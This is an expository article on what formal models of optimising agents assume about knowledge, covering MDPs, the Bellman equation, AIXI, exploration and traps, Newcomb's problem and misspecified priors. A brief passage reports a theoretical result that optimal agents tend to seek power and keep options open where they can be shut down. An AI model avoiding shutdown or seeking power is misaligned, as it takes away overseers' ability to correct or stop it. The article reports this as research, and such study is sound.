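# What formal models of optimising agents assume about the agent's knowledge of its environment and of itself

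## The parts of an optimising-agent model and the knowledge each part needs

An optimising-agent model is a mathematical description of a decision-maker that always takes the best action available to it. Economists use these models to describe consumers and firms, computer scientists use them to design software that plays games or steers robots, and philosophers use them to work out what rational choice requires.

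To rank actions, a modeller has to specify what the agent knows about the world, about what it will do later, and about what follows from the facts it already has. The phrase "perfect knowledge" covers at least five separate assumptions about this knowledge, and a model can include some of them without the others.

### Actions, rewards and policies

Most of these models divide time into steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment (everything outside the agent) returns an observation and a numerical reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) sets this out in a very general form. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives a probability for each action after every possible history. The environment is a rule that gives a probability for each observation and reward,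 given the history and the agent's latest action. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every possible future.

The reward defines the agent's goal. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of its future rewards. This sum usually discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward that comes k steps later by γ^k, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

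Decision theorists use expected utility, a broader notion than expected return. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an act's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. Expected return is the special case in which utility is the discounted sum of rewards. The probabilities must take the act into account because an act can change how likely an outcome is. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Weirich describes a student who overlooks this. The student reasons that he should not study because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, but studying changes his probability of passing.

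### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

Much of the theory uses Markov decision processes, which are simpler than worlds with full histories. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function and a discount rate. The current state must contain everything about the past that affects the future (the Markov property), and in the basic version the agent can see which state it is in. The agent gains nothing by consulting its history, because some optimal policy depends only on the current state and never randomises, a standard result included in the lecture notes *MDP Basics*.

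Sutton and Barto, in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), combine transitions and rewards into one function, p(s′, r | s, a): the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. Write V(s) for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state s. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, which the mathematician Richard Bellman popularised in 1957:

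V(s) = max over a of Σ p(s′, r | s, a) × ( r + γ V(s′) )

The sum runs over every possible next state and reward, and the function p is the environment model. The term V(s′) depends on the agent's own later choices, because it contains another maximum over the action the agent will take in s′, and so on for every step after that. An agent that plans with this equation therefore assumes that it will also choose optimally later. If it expects to follow some other policy π, it has to replace V(s′) with the value of s′ under π, and its best current action may change.

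#### Example: the recycling robot

Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery charge is either high or low. It can search for cans or wait for people to bring them, and when the charge is low it can also go back and recharge. If it searches when the charge is low, the charge stays low with probability β. Otherwise the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, and the robot receives a reward of −3.

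To illustrate the two terms, suppose that a search brings in 2 cans on average and a wait brings in 1, that a search started on a high battery leaves the battery low half the time, and that β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. The best policy is to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low. Its expected return, starting from a high battery, is about 13.8.

Now suppose the designer gets p wrong and gives the robot an environment model with β = 0.9. The robot then calculates that it should keep searching on a low battery. Its battery dies in half of those searches, which lowers its true expected return to 8.75.

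A robot with the correct β can still be wrong about V(s′) if it doesn't know how it will act later. Suppose a fault will make it search whenever the battery is low, whatever it decides beforehand. A policy of searching on a high battery is then worth 8.75 and a policy of waiting is worth 10, so the robot should wait. A robot that knew everything about batteries and cans, but not about its own fault, would search.

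### Five questions behind "perfect knowledge"

Anyone who reads a result about optimal agents can ask the following of the agent in the model:

- Does it know the environment's rules?
- If not, are the true rules among the possibilities it considers?
- Does it stand outside the environment?
- Does it know, or control, its own later choices?
- Does it know everything that its information implies?

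**Knowing the rules** means having the correct dynamics function p. Sutton and Barto call this complete knowledge, and solving the Bellman equation exactly requires it.

**Having the true rules among one's hypotheses** is a weaker requirement. An agent can begin with a set of possible environments, its hypothesis class, give each a prior probability, and update those probabilities as it makes observations. AIXI, an idealised agent that gives some weight to every computable environment, works like this. The agent need not know which environment it is in, but the true one must have a positive probability from the start. Statisticians and computer scientists call this condition realizability, and game theorists call it a grain of truth. It is restrictive because no evidence can raise the probability of an environment that the agent never considered.

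The assumption that the agent **stands outside the environment** is easy to overlook because it is built into the notation. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate it in *Embedded Agency* with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, he can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself. For Alexei, the world is a function that takes actions and returns rewards, and he picks the action with the highest reward. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic", and Meulemans and colleagues call them decoupled.

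Emmy, the other character, is an embedded agent, meaning she is part of the world she is trying to improve. Her choice is also part of that world, and she will make only one choice, so it is unclear what she is comparing when she asks how another action would have turned out. She is also smaller than the world and cannot store a complete model of it. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds that a complete model of the world would include a complete model of Emmy, which would be as large as Emmy herself.

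Meulemans and colleagues formalise the embedded picture by changing what the agent has beliefs about. Their decoupled agent assigns probabilities to environments, while their embedded agent assigns them to "universes", each of which combines an environment with a policy for the agent itself. The embedded agent therefore has a self-model, in the form of probabilities for its own actions, and what it learns about itself can change what it expects of others. For instance, if another agent runs the same software, the embedded agent's own behaviour is evidence about that agent.

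A decoupled agent can still be poorly informed. Sutton and Barto draw the boundary around the agent at the limit of what it can change at will, and the agent may know a lot or a little about what lies on either side.

Knowing one's later choices differs from controlling them, but the Bellman equation treats the two alike. Weirich describes a common view on which a person directly controls only what she can do at once, so she must make each choice in a sequence when its time comes. Yet the usual definition of optimal value takes a maximum over whole policies, as if the agent could select all its later actions together. This is harmless in an ordinary Markov decision process with the same rewards and discounting throughout, because a later self with the same beliefs will want to continue the plan. When later preferences conflict with the plan, theorists disagree about whether an agent should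 predict its later choices (sophisticated choice) or bind itself to a plan (resolute choice).

**Knowing everything one's information implies** is called logical omniscience. As an example of its absence, Sutton and Barto describe a person who knows exactly how a Rubik's cube works but still cannot solve it. Similarly, the rules of backgammon are public and the position on the board is a Markov state, but the game has about 10^20 states, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of the time. Uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has is called logical uncertainty, and ordinary Bayesian theory cannot represent it. Unlike the person with the cube, AIXI does not know the rules of its world but works out every consequence of each rule it considers.

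### Knowing the odds, and who knows them

Even if the answer to all five questions is yes, the agent may not be able to predict what its actions will do. The robot that knows β = 0.5 does not know whether its next search will drain the battery, and its expected return of 13.8 is an average over lucky and unlucky runs. An agent may also know the rules without knowing which state it is in. In *Agent Design Space*, part of a textbook on artificial intelligence, Poole and Mackworth give the example of a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms and can assign only probabilities to the diseases causing them. They distinguish this uncertainty about the present from uncertainty about what an action will do.

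A model must also distinguish what the agent knows from what the theorist studying it knows. Sutton and Barto ran simple learning agents on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions whose average rewards the agents had to discover by trial. One agent always chose the action with the highest average reward so far. It found the best action in only about a third of the problems and received an average reward of about 1 per step, compared with a possible 1.55. Sutton and Barto could report this because they had set the average rewards themselves, but the agent could not tell whether it had found the best action.

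*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies policies that are optimal for a given reward function in a fully specified environment. The theorist, not the agent, is uncertain, because the theorist may not know which reward function the agent will have. When the paper describes an action as "probably" optimal, the probability is over possible reward functions.

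In economics, rational expectations models deliberately have people forecast with the model's own probabilities. Thomas Sargent, one of the approach's pioneers, told Evans and Honkapohja in *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent* (2005), "All agents inside the model, the econometrician, and God share the same model." Critics in the 1970s objected that this assumed people knew far too much. Sargent and others responded by building models in which people start with mistaken beliefs and learn from data, to see where those beliefs would settle. Under a broad set of conditions, they settled close to rational expectations, but the result depended on how much information the modellers had given people at the outset, such as which variables to look at.

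A designer's knowledge can also replace the agent's. Suppose a designer gives an agent a table of the best achievable return for every action in every state. The agent can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest entry for its current state. It does not need to know p, because the designer has already computed the entries. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that an agent has a model of its environment.

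### Newcomb's problem

Expected utility depends on the probability of each state of the world "if the agent performs the act", and that phrase has two readings. Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case for telling them apart.

An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

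| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory values an act by the payoff the agent should expect on learning that it has performed the act, using the ordinary conditional probability of each state given the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, taking one box has an expected payoff of $990,000 and taking both has an expected payoff of $11,000. The theory therefore recommends taking one box, as it does whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

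Causal decision theory values an act by what it would cause. The money is already in place, and the agent's choice can't change that. If q is the agent's probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever q is. Causal decision theory therefore recommends taking both.

People who favour taking one box point out that those who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrational choices. Some add that a sensible person would cultivate a habit of taking one box before meeting the predictor, even though doing so is still a mistake when the choice comes. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holds that Newcomb cases support the causal theory and other published examples support the evidential one, so neither is right as it stands.

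Causal and evidential reasoners can disagree even without a predictor. Meulemans and colleagues use two identical copies of an AI agent, each of which must cooperate or defect without contact with the other. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A causal reasoner defects, while an evidential reasoner cooperates because its own choice is excellent evidence of its copy's choice. The disagreement does not arise in a standard Markov decision process, because the next state depends on the current state and the action, and nothing in the environment has separately predicted what the agent will do.

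The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that in Newcomb's problem, an agent who knows its own beliefs and desires already has any evidence about the prediction that its choice could provide. Evidential decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes, as causal decision theory does. Critics replied that some agents lack this self-knowledge, and that a theory of rational choice should cover them too.

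Many results about optimal agents assume that the answer to all five questions is yes. For example, Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where an agent can be shut down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. This leaves open how much of that behaviour to expect from an agent that has to learn the rules, is part of the world it models, cannot be sure what it will do later, or runs out of time before it finishes thinking.

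## Agents that start with a prior instead of a known environment

Unlike the recycling robot, which started out with a model of its environment, whether right or wrong, a learning agent has to form one from what it observes. The most general theory of such agents comes from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who introduced AIXI in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) begins with an agent that knows the true probabilities of its environment, then replaces those probabilities in the Bellman equation with a weighted average over many possible environments.

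The agent no longer has to know the rules of its environment, but it needs a prior, and its behaviour can depend heavily on the choice of prior.

### How a Bayesian agent learns and plans

The agent starts with a hypothesis class M and a prior weight w(ν) for each environment ν in M. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, set out the standard version, which assumes that the true environment is in M. The agent predicts with the mixture ξ, the weighted average of all these environments:

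ξ = Σ w(ν) × ν

After a history h, it updates each weight by Bayes' rule:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) × ν(h) / ξ(h)

Here ν(h) is the probability that ν assigns to the observations and rewards in h, given the agent's actions. Suppose the recycling robot thinks β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. It searches on a low battery, and the battery dies. The probability of this was 0.5 under β = 0.5, 0.1 under β = 0.9 and 0.3 under the mixture. The weight on β = 0.5 therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.83.

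To plan, the agent solves a Bellman equation in which the history replaces the state and the mixture replaces p:

V(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) × ( r + γ V(h′) )

The new history h′ is h followed by action a, observation o and reward r. The agent calculates V(h′) with the weights it would have after seeing o and r, so its plan accounts for what it might learn. An action with a poor immediate reward can be the best choice if its result would improve later decisions enough.

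A policy that maximises V is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it has the highest expected return under the agent's prior. It can still do badly in the real environment if the prior is misleading.

The other four assumptions behind "perfect knowledge" remain: the true environment is in M, and the agent is outside that environment, keeps maximising V at every later step, and completes every calculation.

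### The AIXI equation

AIXI is a Bayesian agent whose hypothesis class contains every computable environment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its simplest version in one line, which is easier to read as two:

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × W

W = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

The symbols have the following meanings:

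- k is the current step and m is the last step of the agent's life.
- aₖ, oₖ and rₖ are the action, observation and reward at step k.
- q is a program that might be the environment. It takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards.
- U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits, so 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its prior weight. A program that is 10 bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight.
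- W is the total weight of the programs that produce a particular sequence of observations and rewards in response to a particular sequence of actions.
- Each max chooses an action and each Σ adds up over what the agent might then observe. They alternate because the agent sees the result of one action before it chooses the next. "Arg max" means the action that achieves the maximum.

AIXI learns by eliminating programs. W counts only programs that reproduce everything the agent has observed so far, so a program drops out as soon as its output contradicts an observation. This version of AIXI adds up undiscounted rewards over a finite lifetime, while versions with an infinite lifetime discount rewards.

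The class includes random environments, because a random environment is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones. Its environments don't have to satisfy the Markov property, have a visible state, or let an agent undo its mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that the class contains a "heaven", where the reward is always 1, and a "hell", where it is always 0. The class excludes environments that no program can compute.

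No computer can run AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no program can even produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, although a program can do this for a version of AIXI that accepts slightly less than the best result. Hutter's 2012 survey describes a much simpler approximation that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

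### Why predictions converge only along the path taken

AIXI's prior comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, in which a predictor watches a sequence and does not act. If a program generates the sequence, the predictor makes at most about 1.4 mistakes per bit of the program's length, even over an infinite sequence, according to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

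The guarantee rests on one inequality. If μ is the true environment, then for every history h:

ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) × μ(h)

This holds because w(μ) × μ is one of the terms that add up to ξ. If w(μ) is one thousandth, the mixture's probability for the whole history is at least one thousandth of the true probability, however long the history is. Persistently bad predictions would push it below that limit, so bad predictions must become rare.

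The inequality also holds for an agent that acts, but it applies only to the history that occurs. As a result, according to Leike and Hutter, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy, but its estimates for actions it doesn't take may stay wrong.

The update rule cannot separate two environments that differ only in what follows an action the agent never takes. Both give the same probability to every history the agent sees, so the ratio of their weights never changes. Leike and colleagues add that the weights concentrate on environments that look the same to the agent as the true one, and generally not on the true one alone. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) acknowledged that the convergence results for acting agents were much weaker than those for passive prediction.

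### Example: a safe action and an untried one

An agent has two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step forever. The untried action leads permanently to a reward of either 1 or 0 per step, and the agent assigns probability p to the reward being 1.

The safe action is worth 0.5 / (1 − γ) and the untried action is worth p / (1 − γ), so the Bayes-optimal agent takes the untried action only if p is greater than 0.5. With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, the values are 5 and 4, so the agent takes the safe action.

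It then receives 0.5, as both hypotheses predicted, so p stays at 0.4 and the calculation is the same at every later step. If the good case is true, the agent misses half of the available reward forever, even though it always predicts its own rewards correctly. A more patient agent would do the same, because the factor 1 − γ appears in both values and cancels out.

The answer changes if the agent can return to the safe action after a bad result. Trying the untested action is then worth 10 in the good case and 4.5 in the bad case (0 for one step, then 0.5 per step with discounting). At p = 0.4 this averages 6.7, so the agent tries it. The agent would do the same at any p above about 0.09, and this threshold falls towards zero as γ approaches 1. An agent that plans through its future updates therefore explores a lot when it can recover from mistakes, but may not explore at all when they are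 permanent.

### AIXI need not become optimal

Hutter conjectured that AIXI would eventually perform as well as an agent that knew the environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of this standard. Both compare the value of the agent's policy with the best value available from its current position:

- An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two shrinks to zero in every environment in the class.
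- An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over time shrinks to zero. It can go on making serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Laurent Orseau disproved the conjecture in *Optimality issues of universal greedy agents with static priors*. As Lattimore and Hutter explain, he proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is even weakly asymptotically optimal across all computable environments. His key step was showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. This surprised researchers who had assumed that a Bayesian agent would work out for itself how much to explore.

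Lattimore and Hutter extended the strong version of the result to every policy that never randomises. Their proof resembles the example above. In one environment, "up" pays 0.5 and "down" pays 0. A policy that becomes optimal there must, after some time T, stop making long runs of "down". They construct a second environment that is identical until T. After T, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for each further "down". The agent never makes such a run, so it cannot tell the two environments apart. In the second environment, it earns at most 0.5 per step, while a better policy is worth at least 0.75.

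Whether this is a defect in AIXI depends on the standard used to judge it. In a later paper, *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013), Orseau kept the result but described AIXI's behaviour as "still the most rational one". For the agent with p = 0.4, the untried action is a bad bet given its beliefs, but a guarantee of eventual optimality would require the agent to take that bet anyway.

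### Dogmatic priors

Orseau's theorem covers every fixed prior, but proving that an agent fails takes only one environment where it falls short. Leike and Hutter found that the choice of prior can make AIXI follow almost any policy, including a very poor one.

A dogmatic prior is constructed from any computable policy π and an ordinary universal mixture ξ. The construction adds an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent ever departs from π. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

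While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so the agent's experience never changes the ratio between their weights. If all values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that departs from π gets nothing from ν and at most 1 from ξ. Departing is therefore worth at most ε / (1 + ε), which is 0.0099 when ε = 0.01, so the agent will stick to π as long as it expects π to be worth more than 0.01.

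Leike and Hutter give the example of a task with a reward of 1 for each bit the agent predicts correctly. If the dogmatic prior is built around a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI averages a reward of one third per step, while random guessing would average one half. The threat fails only if the agent cares about nothing beyond the next reward.

Leike and Hutter agree that the dogmatic prior is unnatural, but there is no accepted test of what a natural prior is. AIXI's prior depends on the choice of universal machine U, since a program can be short on one machine and long on another. In Solomonoff prediction, changing U changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. One could require that U be able to imitate a standard reference machine with only a short extra program, but with ε = 0.01 the dogmatic machine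 needs only about 7 extra bits. This requirement would also involve choosing the reference machine.

The same paper weakens an earlier argument for AIXI. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of computable environments, because for any rival policy, the class contains an environment that gives the original policy more reward than the rival.

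In the narrower class of Markov decision processes where the agent can always get from any state to any other, a Bayes-optimal agent does become strongly asymptotically optimal, provided it looks further and further ahead as time passes.

### Adding exploration

A designer can make an agent explore more than its prior recommends. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's failure to converge. An agent that uses it repeats three steps:

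1. Pick one environment at random, using the current posterior weights as the probabilities.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment for a period long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted reward.
3. Update the weights and pick again.

The true environment's weight does not shrink to zero, so the agent keeps picking it from time to time and acting on it. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best available value shrinks to zero. The agent can still make bad mistakes at any point, but they become less likely over time.

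In the safe-or-untried example, an agent with p = 0.4 has a 40% chance of picking the good case on each draw, so it will almost certainly try the new action within ten draws. The table shows what each agent earns per step in the long run.

| Agent | Good case | Bad case | Average at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in both cases. In the bad case, this is because no action can earn anything once the agent is trapped, so every action is optimal. The Bayes-optimal agent is not asymptotically optimal in the good case, but by its own probabilities it earns more on average than Thompson sampling.

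Exploration can lose an agent a lot of reward even without traps. Leike and colleagues describe a choice among n + 1 actions. One is known to give a reward slightly below 1, exactly one of the others gives 1, and the rest give 0. With 100 unknown actions and a known action that gives 0.95, a sufficiently impatient Bayes-optimal agent takes the known action and, over 100 steps, gets 5 units less reward than it would from always taking the best action. Thompson sampling tries about 50 actions before it finds the best one, and loses about 50 units.

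Epsilon-greedy exploration is a simpler method, in which the agent usually takes the action that looks best but takes a random action with some small probability. Designers often reduce this probability as the agent learns, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that an agent exploring at a rate of 1/t may never learn about features that appear only at increasingly rare moments. Other methods direct exploration towards whatever the agent expects to learn most from. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that one such agent, Inq, is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment if its planning horizon is bounded. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility proof does not apply to Inq because Inq randomises.

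### Exploration where mistakes are irreversible

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem of traps by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other state. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption and prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, then any event you can describe will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about.

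An asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything, because it can never rule out a hidden reward behind an action it has stopped taking. If it repeatedly has opportunities to destroy itself, each with at least some fixed chance of success, it eventually will. It avoids this only if those opportunities stop. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that condition incapacitated, since a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that no course of action yields near-maximal reward forever, because an agent with such an option could safely stop exploring. Even without that assumption, the conclusion applies to all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time.

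Leike and colleagues reach a compatible result about regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. Thompson sampling's average regret per step falls to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes. If it can't recover, a single trap can reduce its reward at every later step.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of deferring falls to zero. In a small simulated environment with permanent traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, and it requires a mentor who already knows enough to explore safely.

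### AIQI, a universal agent without an environment model

All the universal agents described so far keep a model of the environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents one that does not, called Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI). A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action now and following a given policy afterwards. Kim and Lee developed AIQI from Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own actions as well as its environment.

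Kim and Lee's AIQI applies Bayesian learning to returns. Each of its hypotheses takes a history and an action and gives probabilities for the total discounted reward over the next H steps. At each step, AIQI averages these predictions for each action and chooses the action with the highest result, except that with a small probability τ it acts at random. It does not simulate the environment or plan a sequence of actions. Since it learns an action's true return only H steps later, it updates on completed returns at regular intervals of at least H steps.

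With settings chosen for a given distance ε, AIQI's value provably comes within ε of the best available value eventually and stays there, with probability 1. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem's settings make AIQI predict rewards 66 steps ahead and act at random at most once in 1,000 steps on average.

The theorem requires an unusual form of the grain-of-truth condition, in which AIQI's hypotheses must include the rule that correctly predicts its own returns. Those returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend in turn on its hypotheses. Kim and Lee show that the condition can hold if the agent has access to a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. Although AIQI does not need a model of its environment, it requires an assumption about itself that AIXI does not.

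Its random actions also carry the risk that Cohen and colleagues describe. With two actions and τ = 0.001, AIQI takes the untried action by chance about once every 2,000 steps, even when its estimates favour the safe one. If the bad case is true, it will eventually fall into the trap, and its performance there will count as optimal under the guarantee.

AIQI and AIXI also differ when they learn from a record of someone else's behaviour. If a careless policy generated the record, AIQI learns what each action was worth when careless actions followed it, which may make a good action look bad. AIXI learns the environment's rules from the record and works out what each action would be worth if it acted well afterwards. Hutter proved that if some policy can become optimal from such a record, AIXI does too. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI sometimes fails to become even approximately optimal.

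## When the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses

Nearly every guarantee for AIXI and similar agents assumes that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. An agent that a computer can run has a much smaller hypothesis class than AIXI's, and that class will usually exclude the true environment. When it does, statisticians call the agent's prior misspecified.

### Why the true environment is usually missing

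An embedded agent cannot store a complete model of a world that includes itself. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) argues that an agent also cannot use a hypothesis that takes more computation than the agent has, so every environment in its hypothesis class must be simpler to compute than the agent. The real world is not simpler, because it contains the agent's own hardware and other agents. Gelb quotes the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy: "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity." The agent assigns this belief probability 1, so no observation can correct it.

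Even an agent that stands outside its environment can lack the true environment among its hypotheses. Alexei would have this problem if his video game were more complex than his brain. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) adds that an exact Markov description of the real world would need an astronomically large set of states.

A commenter on Gelb's article objected that an agent can sometimes test a hypothesis without being able to compute it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network and returns either the size of the largest group of nodes that are all linked to each other, or the size of the largest group in which no two nodes are linked. Both are very slow to compute for large networks. But the agent can ask for the function's value on a network where every node is linked to every other. The first function returns the total number of nodes and the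 second returns 1, so the agent can tell which it is from one answer. Another commenter accepted the example but called such cases contrived. It is very unlikely that anyone will find a hypothesis class that a designer can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two possibilities: that the probability of heads is 1/3, or that it is 2/3. The agent initially gives each a probability of 1/2.

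Heads is twice as likely under the 2/3 hypothesis as under the 1/3 hypothesis, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them. After h heads and t tails, the odds are 2^(h − t) to 1. A lead of seven heads makes the agent more than 99% certain that the probability of heads is 2/3, and a lead of seven tails makes it equally certain of 1/3.

With a fair coin, such leads are common. After 100 tosses, there is a 48% chance that the agent is more than 99% certain of one of its two false hypotheses. After 10,000 tosses, the chance is 94%. The lead returns to zero infinitely often, so the agent keeps swinging between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

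This can cost the agent money. When it is nearly certain that the probability of heads is 2/3, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the next toss is heads, although the ticket is worth only 50 cents on average. After a long run of tails, it will overpay for tickets on tails. If the agent had given the fair coin a prior probability of even one in a thousand, a few hundred tosses would normally have been enough to give that hypothesis most of the probability.

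### Where misspecified beliefs settle

The statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what happens in general. He considered observations drawn independently from a fixed distribution P that may not be in the agent's class. For each hypothesis Q, define its divergence from the truth as

D(Q) = Σ P(x) × log₂( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over the possible observations x. D(Q) is the average number of bits by which Q predicts worse than the true distribution. Berk proved that, under some technical conditions, the agent's belief concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. If only one hypothesis has the smallest divergence, the agent becomes certain of it, but if several tie, the belief may never settle. In the coin example, the two hypotheses tie, each with a divergence of 0.085 bits per toss.

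The closest hypothesis may still be far from the truth. If the coin lands heads 51% of the time, 2/3 is slightly closer than 1/3, so the agent eventually becomes certain that the probability is 2/3. Berk's measure of closeness also depends only on how accurate a hypothesis's predictions are, not on how much an agent would lose by acting on the wrong ones.

Berk's theorem does not apply if the observations follow a changing pattern. Gelb describes an agent that assumes it is seeing independent tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and initially considers every bias equally likely. If the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails, the agent's probability of heads settles at 1/2, which matches the average even though it is wrong for every toss. If the tosses come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the agent never finds a good approximation.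 At the end of each run, it gives a probability of about 2/3 to the outcome that has just stopped appearing, and it takes longer to correct itself each time.

Part of the Bayesian guarantee survives, because the inequality behind Solomonoff prediction, ξ(h) ≥ w(ν) × ν(h), holds for every hypothesis ν in the class, whether or not ν is true. MIRI describes the result as bounded loss, meaning that over any number of observations, the agent's predictions are at most log₂(1/w(ν)) bits worse in total than those of ν. The coin agent starts with weights of 1/2, so its predictions are never more than one bit worse in total than those of the better of its two hypotheses. But over 1,000 tosses, each hypothesis is itself about 85 bits worse on average than the true distribution.

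By the same reasoning, AIXI in a world that no program can compute would still predict almost as well as any computable predictor. According to MIRI, however, the existing optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. Without realizability, an agent's stated probabilities may not match how often things happen, and its estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes may be badly wrong.

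### Savage's small worlds

Taken literally, expected utility theory requires a person to choose once among complete plans for life, allowing for everything that might happen. Leonard Savage, whose book *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave the theory its best-known axioms, considered this impossible and suggested that people make decisions within simplified "small worlds".

In Savage's best-known example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. This small world has only two states, "good egg" and "rotten egg", each covering a vast number of complete descriptions of the world. A six-egg omelette counts as a final outcome, although its value depends on things the model omits, such as how many people are coming to breakfast. Savage acknowledged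 that a small world could give different probabilities from a fuller description, and he had no general rule for choosing a good small world.

A small world can leave things out without being false. For example, it can omit the rest of the kitchen if an egg has a 10% chance of being rotten whatever is happening there. But each of an ordinary Bayesian agent's hypotheses must give a probability to every observation the agent could make, so an agent that can model only part of its environment has to invent probabilities for the rest. The alternative is to let a hypothesis leave some probabilities unspecified.

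### Robust Markov decision processes

A robust Markov decision process does this for transitions. Instead of one distribution over next states and rewards, each state s and action a has a set of possible distributions, P(s, a). The agent plans for the worst member of each set:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′, r) × ( r + γ V(s′) )

This is the Bellman equation with a minimum added. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the standard treatments in 2005. Appel and Kosoy note that the model is equivalent to a game between two players with opposite interests, one choosing the action and the other the distribution.

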